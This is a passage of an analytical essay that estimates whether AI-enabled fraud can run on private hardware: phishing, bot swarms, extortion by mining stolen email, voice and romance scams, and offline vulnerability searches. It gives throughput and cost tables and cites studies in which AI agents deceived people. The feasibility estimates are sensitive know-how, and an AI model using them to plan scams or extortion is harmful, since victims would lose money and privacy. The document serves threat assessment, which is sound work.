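- K3 on a 64 GB laptop needs about 12 hours per person, or 4.6 years in total.
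- DeepSeek-R1 on the workstation needs under a minute per person, or at most two days in total if it doesn't reason first.
- V4 Flash on the 128 GB MacBook Pro needs about 32 seconds per person, or 29 hours in total.

In the Storm experiment, only 10% of the people who clicked did so almost immediately, and another 10% took between a week and a month. A phishing campaign can usually wait days for its text, so the main constraint on a private machine is how much text it can produce.

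### Simulated campaigns on old chips

Puri simulated whole campaigns and found that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. Puri chose historical cases to set a realistic scale. The spear-phishing case follows a 2015 fraud in which criminals posing as employees took more than $46 million from the network equipment maker Ubiquiti. In the simulation, a model sends about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks. The bot case copies a network of 13,000 accounts that posted roughly 65,000 tweets about the Brexit referendum, also over two weeks. Two more cases cover voice cloning and fake nude images.

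For each case, Puri split the work into pieces of text, images and audio, then measured how much calculation and memory traffic each piece needed on an Nvidia V100, a 2017 data-centre chip. Puri ran thousands of simulations, varying the message length, number of days and model size, from 2 to 30 billion parameters. Puri then multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for work the simulation left out, such as researching victims or reasoning before each answer. Ten V100s were enough for the upper estimate in every case, and Puri notes that ten used ones cost only thousands of dollars.

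The text campaigns are also small enough to compare with the machines in the earlier sections. This table uses Puri's cases and the largest values in the simulation's ranges, before applying the tenfold allowance.

| Campaign | Tokens written | Tokens per second needed | Laptops running K3 | Share of one workstation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 emails of 230 tokens in 14 days | 2.3 million | 1.9 | 6 | 9% |
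| 65,000 posts of 75 tokens in 14 days | 4.9 million | 4.0 | 13 | 19% |
| 25,000 emails of 500 tokens in 15 days | 12.5 million | 9.6 | 30 | 45% |
| 100,000 posts of 100 tokens in 15 days | 10 million | 7.7 | 24 | 36% |

A single workstation could generate the text for any of these campaigns with a 671-billion-parameter model, more than 20 times the largest size Puri considered. With the tenfold allowance, the biggest campaign would need five workstations. On the 64 GB laptop, the 48-billion-parameter Kimi-Linear generates 8.9 tokens per second, enough for every campaign in the table except the third.

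The weak point is still the unproven assumption that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough. Puri cites some evidence for it, including an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which models as small as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones. But persuading someone with a single message is easier than impersonating a colleague through ten emails, and the simulation measures only how much text the model must produce, not whether an employee would transfer the money. It also assumes the attacker already controls the company email accounts, and getting that control may be the hardest part of the fraud.

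Puri also compares the campaigns with ordinary uses of AI, to show that governments couldn't stop them by restricting access to chips. The paper says that every business or research workload it examined needs more computing than every harmful campaign. Its own table doesn't support so strong a claim. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 68,000 trillion operations to write the 65,000 posts. The table gives these amounts, in trillions of operations:

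- 10 to 100 for transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre
- 100 to 1,000 for screening a day's email at a company of 1,000 people
- 10,000 to 100,000 for recognising objects during four hours of driving
- 100,000 to 1 million for predicting the structures of 559 proteins
- 1 million to 10 million for training an engine that recommends products or adverts

The first two figures are far below the bot campaign's. The email figure is low partly because of an arithmetic error. The paper multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails and 100 tokens and gets 800,000, but the product is 10 million. Correcting this raises the estimate to about 10,000 trillion operations, still less than the bot campaign's posts need.

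Puri's policy argument still holds, since it only requires that harmful and ordinary workloads overlap. A limit tight enough to stop someone from generating 65,000 short posts would also stop a biology lab from predicting a few hundred protein structures.

### Bot accounts that post and bot accounts that answer

The Brexit accounts averaged five tweets each over two weeks. An operator can generate posts like these in advance and schedule them, so the tolerable reply time L is days and only the total volume matters.

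Human review matters more to the cost than computing does. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) compares AI-written propaganda with human-written propaganda, using the share of the model's outputs that are good enough to use. In simplified form, the model is cheaper when

(cost of generating a post + cost of checking it) / share usable < cost of a human-written post

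If a person charges $1 to write a post and 10 cents to check one, the model is cheaper as long as more than about 10% of its posts are usable. A lower share also means generating more posts. If only a quarter were usable, producing 65,000 good ones in two weeks would take 16 tokens per second. One workstation could still do it, while K3 would need 49 laptops. The same paper reports that GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote propaganda articles nearly as persuasive as those from real covert campaigns. Models that run on a good laptop today are much stronger than GPT-3, so short political posts probably don't need a large model.

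Accounts that join conversations have a much shorter L. To reply in a busy thread, an account might read 500 tokens and write 75. K3 on a laptop takes about 21 minutes per reply. V4 Flash on the MacBook takes under three seconds, fast enough for about 34,000 replies a day.

Suppose an operator wants 1,000 accounts to respond to a news story within ten minutes. One MacBook would need 43 minutes, but the replies don't depend on each other, so five MacBooks could meet the deadline. Laptops running K3 would miss it no matter how many the operator used, because each would take more than ten minutes to write one reply.

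Researchers have started to study accounts that coordinate by themselves. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) sorts AI-enabled influence operations into four levels. At the second level, many accounts with distinct personalities push the same message, but people still direct most of what they do. A "malicious AI swarm" goes further because its agents keep their identities or roles over time, share information, adapt to feedback, and pursue a common goal with some autonomy. Someone who uses a chatbot to manage 50 accounts doesn't have a swarm by this definition.

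Agents that respond to feedback have to read more. If each agent read 5,000 tokens of replies and shared notes before it posted, V4 Flash would need about eight seconds per post, and K3 on a laptop would need about three hours. A swarm on private machines would therefore almost certainly use a small model.

It is less clear how well swarms influence real people. Some of the 2026 research, such as *IO Factory* (2026), simulates influence campaigns, and a simulation is better evidence that agents can coordinate than that anyone changes their mind. The Brexit case provides a realistic number of posts, but a large number of posts isn't evidence that they changed many votes.

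### Extortion tailored to each victim

Most of the campaigns so far start from public information, but criminals who have already broken into someone's computer have much more to work with. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers have had to choose between attacking millions of people in the same way and studying one valuable target closely. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, is the standard broad attack because almost everyone wants their files back. But a particular person may have a secret they would pay more to protect, and finding it used to take a human reader.

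Carlini and colleagues tested this on about half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. An older tool for finding sensitive data could search the whole collection for $1.50 and found about 300 passwords, but just under 70% of the items it flagged as passwords were genuine. Cheap language models cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, with more than 95% genuine. The extra cost pays off if a stolen password is worth more than 40 cents.

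They then gave a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of one employee's emails at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. Without being told what to look for, it found that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. No other model they tried could do this reliably. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, which was too much for one secret that might not bring in a payment.

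Searching pictures was an even worse investment. At about one cent per image, searching a million pictures from the web would cost $10,000, and the search found 12 with sensitive financial information, or $833 each.

Prices have fallen a lot since then. Another test in the same paper cost $3 per million tokens read, so $3,000 would have paid for about a billion tokens. At the $0.08 per million that SemiAnalysis measured for K3 on rented chips, a billion tokens cost $80, which lowers the cost per employee from $20 to about 53 cents. This is the cost of computing, not a retail price, and it assumes the renter keeps the chips fully busy. Reading is usually cheaper than writing, though, so the estimate shouldn't be far too low. K3 is also much more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the capability that made the 2025 attack expensive is now available in a model that anyone can download.

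On private machines, the same billion tokens would take

- 67 years with K3 on a 64 GB laptop, or 164 days for one average employee
- about 15 days with V4 Flash on the 128 GB MacBook, or 2.4 hours per employee
- 6.4 days with DeepSeek-R1 on the workstation, or about an hour per employee.

For anyone with more than the slowest laptop, the cost of computing is no longer the reason this attack is unprofitable. Breaking into the computers, copying the data and collecting the money still cost as much as before. There is also little evidence of how much the attack would earn. The only example is one affair in one set of 25-year-old business emails, and nobody knows what share of people have a secret that a model could find and that they would pay to hide.

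The attacker can tolerate many mistakes. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attack loses only 10% of its value. A small model that misses half of the secrets could still be the better choice if it reads ten times as fast.

### When a large model is worth the wait

A large model on a slow machine is a poor choice for most of these campaigns. K3 on a laptop can personalise emails for about two people a day, so it would get only about two clicks a day even if everyone clicked. V4 Flash on the MacBook can personalise emails for about 2,700 people a day, which would produce about 270 clicks at the 10% click rate in Czybik and colleagues' field test. Small models are an even better choice for generic spam, scheduled posts and bot replies, because quality matters less and failures have almost no consequences.

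A large model is useful for mass campaigns when they depend on understanding a lot of material about each person, as with tailored extortion or phishing that approaches the 24.2% human writers achieved. Running the model at that scale requires a workstation or rented chips. Even with 1,000 tokens of reasoning per email, the workstation could cover all 3,310 people in about four days.

The laptop running K3 is still fast enough for an attacker with only a few high-value targets. Czybik and colleagues cite an industry estimate that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is involved in 66% of data breaches. The laptop would take less than three days to read up on five executives and write to each of them, not counting time spent reasoning.

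## Fraud by live voice, video and chat

A fraudster can wait three days for five good emails, but a person on the telephone expects an answer almost at once. The usual gap between turns is about 200 milliseconds, and *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages in which it averaged 59 milliseconds. Putting a sentence together takes well over a second, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, so people start planning their answer while the other person is still talking.

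AI callers are much slower than that, even on hosted services. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same recorded lines to three voice agents that negotiate freight prices, and timed the replies at the listener's end. The median wait was 2.4 to 3.1 seconds (*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*).

So if AI calls work at all, the tolerable reply time L must be well above 200 milliseconds. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people talked to virtual-reality characters that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. They felt significantly less engaged at 6.5 seconds than at 4. The two longer waits felt shorter when the character made a thoughtful gesture and said "hmm". But these people knew they were talking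 to software, and someone who thinks the bank is calling may be less patient, so two seconds is a safer value for L than four.

### Where the seconds go

Most voice agents chain three models together. One turns speech into text, a language model writes the reply, and a third turns the reply into speech. The software also has to decide that the caller has finished talking, and the audio has to travel in both directions:

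wait = detecting the end of the turn + reading the caller's words + (tokens in the first sentence / s) + speech synthesis + network

Speech recognition adds little delay because it runs while the software is still checking whether the caller has finished. Speech synthesis often starts as soon as the model has written the first sentence of its reply. On consumer graphics cards, writing that sentence accounts for most of the delay, according to *PredGen* (2025). The paper's method shortens the delay by drafting a reply while the user is still speaking.

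*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) budgets 150 to 300 milliseconds for speech detection and recognition, about 500 for the language model and 100 to 200 for speech synthesis, at most a second in total. Real systems take longer. The fastest agent Popoca Moran and colleagues tested took 1.8 seconds when it had nothing to look up. The language model took about 0.7 seconds and moving the audio took 0.2, which leaves roughly 0.9 for detecting the end of the turn and synthesizing speech. Calling another program, such as to check a price, added about a second. A real telephone network would add more delay.

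A data centre doesn't guarantee a fast reply either. One of the three agents was OpenAI's GPT-Live, a single model that listens and speaks. About 1.4 seconds of its 2.4-second delay came from sending audio through the network and OpenAI's service, and running a model on a private machine avoids much of that.

### Which private machines can keep up

Suppose the caller's last remark is 10 tokens long, the reply's first sentence is 15, and everything except the language model takes 1.1 seconds, as it does in that fastest agent. Suppose also that the machine has already processed the earlier conversation and the model answers without reasoning first.

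| Machine and model | Reading the remark | Writing the first sentence | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB laptop, Kimi K3 | 21 seconds | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |
| The same laptop, Kimi-Linear | about 1.1 seconds | 1.7 seconds | about 3.9 seconds |
| Workstation, Kimi K2 | about 0.25 seconds | 0.7 seconds | about 2 seconds |
| 128 GB MacBook Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 0.1 seconds | 0.4 seconds | about 1.6 seconds |

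The reading times in the last three rows are rough estimates. Kimi-Linear's assumes that it reads no faster than it writes.

K3 on the laptop can't sustain a live call at all. Its speech would also stop after the first sentence, because people speak at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens per second, which is ten times as fast as the laptop generates text. The workstation can run a trillion-parameter model fast enough for a call, but only if the model doesn't reason before replying. Even 300 tokens of reasoning would delay a reply by 13 seconds.

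Measurements on smaller models support the estimates. Maslych and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one RTX 4090, and the voice reply started after 1.47 seconds on average. Their users pressed a button when they finished speaking, so a telephone version would need perhaps another half-second to detect the end of a turn. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports a delay of about 0.76 seconds with a language model on the developers' own hardware. Both systems used an online service for speech synthesis, so these results don't prove that a whole call can run privately at those speeds. Puri's simulation found that voice cloning was feasible on consumer hardware.

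### Experiments with AI callers

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a web browser and had it try five kinds of telephone scam, five times each. A researcher played a victim who believed everything. The agent succeeded in 36% of attempts, with success rates from 20% to 60% depending on the type of scam.

The average cost was under $0.75 per successful scam, not counting failed attempts. If failed calls cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1.80. On the same assumption, the bank-transfer scam, which took 26 actions on the bank's website and worked once in five tries, cost about $12.50 per success. The experiment tested whether an agent could carry out the steps, not whether it could persuade anyone.

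Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) did test persuasion, in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* ("vishing" is phishing by voice). They paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and take three calls from an AI. In one of the calls, the AI tried to obtain confidential information such as a password, and 52% of the participants gave it away. The share was 77% among those who had received no warning and 33% among those who had received the strongest one.

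The AI's delay averaged 2.1 seconds or less in three quarters of the calls, so a wait of about two seconds doesn't prevent this kind of deception. Most participants noticed something odd, and after learning that the callers were AI, 82% said they had realized it at once or after a few exchanges, though hindsight probably inflates that figure. The participants were also protecting an invented company's secrets, and people may guard their own secrets more carefully.

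The average scam call lasted 109 seconds, and the model wrote 282 tokens. K3 would take 14 minutes to write that much on the laptop and 13 seconds on the workstation. A call cost $0.39, or $0.50 to $1.16 per success depending on the warning. Speech synthesis made up 72% of the cost and the language model 17%, so running the language model privately would save less than seven cents per call. Privacy is still the main reason to do so, though a fraudster who uses a hosted voice or telephone service gives up some of it.

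A more recent experiment used newer voices but no live calls. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scams and asked how they would respond. Overall compliance was 16.5%, and up to 36% would or might have complied when the caller posed as a relative in distress. Listeners rated some AI voices about as highly as human ones. The paper also estimates that voice phishing loses money with human callers on American wages but would make money with several of the AI models. The recordings had no awkward pauses, so the experiment tested the voices and scripts but not the effect of delay.

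Mishearing may be a bigger practical problem than delay, and a faster language model doesn't fix it. Transcription errors caused most of the failures in many of Fang and colleagues' scams, and Figueiredo and colleagues' system often interrupted people who were spelling out a password. Two of the three agents in the freight study got about 13% of spoken amounts wrong.

### Romance fraud can wait

In romance-baiting, a fraudster befriends someone by text for weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from the organizations that run these scams, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff handled the early stages, which are mostly scripted chat, and senior staff then took over to extract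 the money. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages.

The researchers then ran a week-long experiment in which 22 participants each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a trained member of university staff, and the other was an agent built on the hosted models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the humans persuaded 18% (about four).

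Participants also trusted the AI significantly more. But the two partners recommended different kinds of app, a productivity tool and a puzzle, which could explain part of the gap in compliance. The human partners had six hours of training and lacked a real scammer's experience. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings. The study is good evidence that a model can keep up a friendship by text for a week, but weaker evidence that it outperforms professional criminals.

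Instant replies are a disadvantage in this fraud. Gressel and colleagues had to add random delays of several minutes because an immediate answer would have exposed their agent. L is therefore at least minutes, and often hours, because the agent also went offline at night.

### How many conversations one workstation could carry

The agent's messages were 10 to 30 words long, and the synthetic scam dialogues in the same paper had 30 to 50 turns a day. The table uses the high end of both and counts every turn as a reply the machine has to write, so each conversation takes 50 replies of 40 tokens a day. It also assumes that the machine works 16 hours a day and doesn't reason before replying. The last column is for a machine that can't store each conversation and has to reread 3,000 tokens of background and recent messages before each reply.

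| Machine and model | Time per reply, history stored | Conversations, history stored | Conversations, rereading 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB laptop, Kimi K3 | 3.4 minutes | 5 | 0 |
| Workstation, DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2 | about 2.5 seconds | about 460 | about 145 |
| 128 GB MacBook Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 1.1 seconds | about 1,070 | about 240 |

If half of the messages arrive during four hours in the evening and need answers within minutes, the workstation can handle only about half as many people. Even so, the contrast with telephone fraud is large. The K3 laptop can't hold one telephone conversation, but it could in principle keep up five friendships by text. (K3 does reason before it answers, so the real number is probably one or two.)

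Human workers in these operations each manage dozens of conversations. At 30 each, the 261 people doing scripted chat in the division Gressel and colleagues mapped would handle about 7,800 conversations. Between 17 and 54 workstations could do that work, before allowing for the evening peak.

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was cheaper than a hosted model. That may no longer be true. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested romance scams in a synthetic online environment and found that mid-sized open models cost over 90% less than human labour.

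### Prepared fakes and live ones

A deepfake is a synthetic recording or live image that imitates a real person. If it doesn't have to respond to anyone, the fraudster can make it on slow hardware. A computer could spend all night generating a 30-second voicemail in a grandson's voice, and it would sound the same to his grandmother as one generated in seconds.

Live impersonation is harder, but it doesn't always involve a language model. A person can do the talking while software changes their face. At 25 frames per second, the software has 40 milliseconds for each frame, so it must be fast, but the speed of text generation doesn't matter. Gressel and colleagues found that scam operations routinely used face-swapping for brief "verification" calls with victims. The delays in the telephone table apply only when a language model generates the words.

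News reports of deepfake fraud often don't make this distinction clear. In one case, a finance worker at a British engineering company paid $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Fang and colleagues cite the case without saying whether the fake executive answered live or appeared in footage made beforehand. If the worker only listened to instructions, a slow machine could have prepared the video before the call. If the executive answered unexpected questions, the replies had to come within seconds, but a person using a deepfaked face could have given them. The case shows how much a convincing fake can earn, but it can't be counted as automated live impersonation. Fang and colleagues wrote in the same 2024 paper that people, rather than autonomous agents, were still making scam calls.

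### Whether small models are persuasive enough

Live fraud needs low latency, which a fraudster can get from one good consumer machine. Quality is harder to achieve, because the time limit favours small models and rules out long reasoning. Legitimate businesses face the same tradeoff, and all three freight agents used GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, for at least part of the work.

*Cheap Date?* provides the most direct evidence on model size. Very small models couldn't run a romance scam by themselves, while mid-sized open ones could. But the victims were simulated, and a model that can fool them by text may still fail with a suspicious person on the phone. Figueiredo and colleagues tried open models for their caller but chose GPT-4 Turbo, partly because it was much better at noticing when a victim had stopped cooperating. Models that fit on a gaming graphics card have improved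 greatly since then, so that comparison is out of date.

A better test would randomly assign live calls to a small private model, a large hosted one and a trained human, all speaking in the same voice, and would vary the delay separately. It could be part of an employer's security training, as in Czybik and colleagues' email experiment, so that people would react as they do at work instead of playing a role. If the large model succeeded 52% of the time, the test would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 42% with the small one. Figueiredo and colleagues had 60 people at each level of warning.

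## Finding software vulnerabilities offline

A model that searches a program for flaws has nobody waiting for its answer. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do things its makers didn't intend, such as giving up private data. Anyone can download the source code of an open-source program and study it on a machine with no internet connection. Nobody sees the search, and a failed attempt alerts no one. (Attacks on a running network are different, because its defenders may notice.)

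The model can also check much of its work without human help. For many kinds of flaw, it writes a test input, runs the program on it and checks whether the program crashes. This makes success easy to tell from failure, so repeated tries with a small, fast model can be worthwhile.

By the four-part test, finding software vulnerabilities offline looks like a threat that works on slow hardware. That depends on whether models that fit on a private machine are good enough to find flaws, and whether a flaw still exists when a slow search ends.

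### Small models on one graphics card

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, November 2026) tested small open models on ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark based on real software flaws. For each task, the model gets a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one.

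The researchers tested twelve configurations of Qwen models, which differed in size, generation and precision. Each configuration tried each task three times, for a total of 360 runs, with a two-hour limit per run. The runs all used a single 96 GB graphics card and took about 100 hours of computing.

The models solved 211 of the 360 runs, or 59%. That figure somewhat overstates their ability, because on two of the tasks even an empty file causes the crash. Without those two tasks, they solved 143 of 288 runs, or about half.

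The table separates six easier tasks from the four on which most configurations struggled. It covers the unquantized models and one 8-bit version.

| Model | Easier tasks solved (18 runs) | Harder tasks solved (12 runs) | Median time on a harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 14 | 0 | 8 minutes |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 12 | 0 | 12 minutes |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 17 | 1 | 46 minutes |
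| Qwen3.5, 35 billion, mixture of experts | 13 | 1 | 9 minutes |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 17 | 4 | 75 minutes |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion, mixture of experts | 17 | 4 | 10 minutes |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 17 | 4 | 120 minutes (the limit) |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion, 8-bit | 13 | 8 | 73 minutes |

García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the harder tasks need a model of at least 27 billion parameters because no smaller model solved one, but the evidence for a sharp threshold is weak. The only smaller models they tested came from the oldest generation, and that generation's 27-billion-parameter model solved only 4 of 36 runs on the harder tasks across three precisions. If size made no difference, there would still be about a 12% chance that all four successes came from the larger model. Generation mattered more than size, so a newer small model might solve a harder task.

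Quantization had little effect on what the models solved. In four of the five matched pairs, the quantized and original versions differed by at most one solved run on the harder tasks. In the fifth, the 8-bit Qwen3.8 solved four more runs than the original on the harder tasks and four fewer on the easier ones.

Speed explains two of those four gains. The 8-bit version wrote 41.5 tokens per second, compared with 23.3 for the original, and two of its successful runs used about 180,000 tokens each. At the original's speed, each run would have taken over two hours, so the time limit would have ended both. Someone working at home has no such limit and could leave the slower version running.

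More time helps less than one might expect, though. Among runs that submitted anything, 48.5% succeeded on the first attempt. From the third attempt onwards, each attempt had only about a 3% chance of success. Attempts within a run can be far from independent. One run submitted 243 different files with the same small formatting mistake, so the program rejected every one before reaching the flaw.

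The tasks are also easier than a real search. The model starts with a description of the flaw, whereas someone looking for unknown flaws has to find out where to look. The model also only has to make the program crash, which is usually much easier than taking control of it. Still, progress has been fast. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which eight open models all failed to exploit any recently published flaws.

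### The same work on slower machines

On the harder tasks, the 8-bit Qwen3.8 typically wrote about 150,000 tokens and used its tools 179 times. If each tool call returned as much text as in Zheng and colleagues' software tasks, the model would also read about 69,000 new tokens per run. Kimi K3 would need a week for a run of that size on the 64 GB laptop and about two hours on the workstation.

Qwen3.8 succeeded in 8 of 12 runs, so each success took 1.5 runs on average. If the larger models needed as many tokens and succeeded no more often, a success would take about ten days on the laptop and three hours on the workstation.

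Those times assume the machine stores what it has already read. Otherwise a typical run would process 11.2 million tokens and take the laptop about nine months.

### What the HAWK attack would take offline

A harder search can use thousands of times as many tokens. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. The attack exploits a flaw in HAWK's mathematics rather than in code that implements it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

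Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, found the attack in about 60 hours with occasional guidance from one researcher, who wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack effectively halves the scheme's key strength. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the central idea as infeasible, but another kept working on it until it succeeded.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, notes that the attack extends well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. That makes the attack more worrying for anyone targeted by a slow search, because other designs may have weaknesses that existing tools can find with enough effort.

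Anthropic estimates that the work cost about $100,000 at its prices for outside customers, which for Mythos Preview were $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. That would buy 800 million written tokens if all the money went on writing, or 400 million if half went on reading.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. That work cost roughly the same and took one billion written tokens, or $125,000 at the list price, so the higher estimate for HAWK is plausible.

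| Assumption | Tokens written | Workstation, one request at a time | Workstation, six at once | Laptop running K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the $100,000 went on writing | 400 million | 7 months | 4 months | 38 years |
| All of it went on writing | 800 million | 14 months | 9 months | 77 years |
| As many tokens as the AES work | 1 billion | 18 months | 11 months | 96 years |

Reading would add to these times. At $25 per million tokens, $50,000 buys 2 billion, which the workstation would take two to seven weeks to read. But on Anthropic's price list for a later Mythos model, text that the system has already processed and stored costs a fortieth as much as new text. If much of the reading was of stored text, the dollar figure is a poor guide to how much new text a private machine would have to process.

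Time is a bigger obstacle than money for the workstation. Fourteen months of electricity would cost about $1,550, and the memory would cost $15,600 to $20,700. But matching the 60 hours would take about 107 workstations running six requests each, and their memory would cost $1.7 million to $2.2 million in total.

The conversion also assumes that a private model would need no more tokens than Mythos Preview, and nobody appears to have shown that an open model could find this attack at all. At SemiAnalysis' rates, 800 million tokens from K3 would cost between $64 and $248 on rented chips, if the renter kept the chips busy. Most of the $100,000 therefore paid for a better model. The best models are also getting cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest version costs $40 per million tokens written, which would lower the cost of 800 million tokens to $32,000.

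Checking the result can also be slow. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish on a computer, so a program can confirm that it works. The AES attack is far too slow to run, and two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. A criminal who wants a working attack needs such proofs less, but would still have to sort real flaws from plausible mistakes when there was no quick test.

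### Racing the people who fix flaws

A slow search can also lose its target. Once a program's maintainers learn of a flaw, they can release a patch, and the flaw becomes worthless against everyone who installs it. Suppose that half of a program's flaws disappear this way every H days. A flaw that takes T days to find is then worth, on average,

V × 2^(−T/H)

where V is its value if found at once. If H is a year, the 14-month search on the workstation keeps 44% of the value, and a 60-hour search keeps more than 99%. If H is 90 days, the workstation keeps 4% and the fast search still keeps 98%.

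For example, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack on their scheme in June 2026 and published it in July. A workstation that started when Mythos Preview did would still have had most of a year's work left.

Fast searchers became much more common in 2026. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security company, had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported a much lower forecast for the whole year. The totals somewhat exaggerate the growth in discovery because more organisations can now add flaws to the official list, as the public tracker Zero Day Clock explains.

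Defenders also get the strongest models first. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 for security work only to people it has vetted, while an attacker who wants privacy has to use open-weight models.

But finding flaws quickly helps defenders only if someone fixes them, and fixing them is slow. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives companies and open-source developers access to Mythos models to look for flaws, and also reports flaws itself. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

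The gap between flaws found and confirmed patches is real, but 217 out of 37,966 is a misleading measure of it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and found that it rests partly on a misreading. A better measure is that 629 of 5,087 flaws across 680 open-source projects, or 12%, had confirmed patches by the end of November (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Some of the others were recent, and maintainers may have fixed some without announcing it.

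According to Help Net Security, AI can find more flaws than analysts can check and repair, so people are the bottleneck. Analysts also spend some of their time on false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

### Unknown flaws

A slow searcher's chance of finding a new flaw depends on how often different people find the same ones. Fast searchers will find all the flaws first if programs contain only a few, but a slow searcher can find one that everyone else has missed if there are thousands.

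The available figures suggest there are plenty of undiscovered flaws. VulnCheck found that Anthropic had marked 1,654 of its findings, or 4.4%, as duplicates, and some of those may repeat other entries in its own list. VulnCheck also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Both numbers are small compared with the total number of findings, though neither measures how often a criminal and a defender would find the same flaw. The overlap could grow as more people run similar models on the same popular programs.

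Extra flaws may not help most attackers much, though. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year equalled 1.4% of newly recorded ones, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. If attackers were short of flaws, they would probably use more of the publicly listed ones. But these percentages can't include secret flaws that attackers are using undetected, which are the kind an offline searcher would want.

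SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (May 2026) reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. The criminals' mistakes probably kept the attack from working properly, and the vendor has since patched the flaw.

Searching for unknown flaws is therefore a threat that works on slow hardware, if the attacker has a workstation, a capable model and a target that few others are studying. For a popular program, or a search as large as the one on HAWK, the workstation may finish too late. K3 on a laptop can complete only a few dozen runs a year, which leaves few to spare for the failures that would occur when searching without a description of the flaw.

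### Known flaws that people haven't patched

An attacker who uses a published flaw doesn't have to search for it. They start with a description of it, much as in a CyberGym task, but defenders can already be patching it, so the attacker has limited time.

VulnCheck's report gives the time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence that attackers had used it, for the 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026:

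| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 31.5% |
| 1 to 4 years later | 93 | 18.8% |
| More than 4 years later | 55 | 11.1% |

For 61% of these flaws, the first evidence of an attack came more than a month after publication, which is enough time for even the laptop to reproduce a flaw. The attacks may have started earlier, because attackers can use a flaw for some time before anyone notices.

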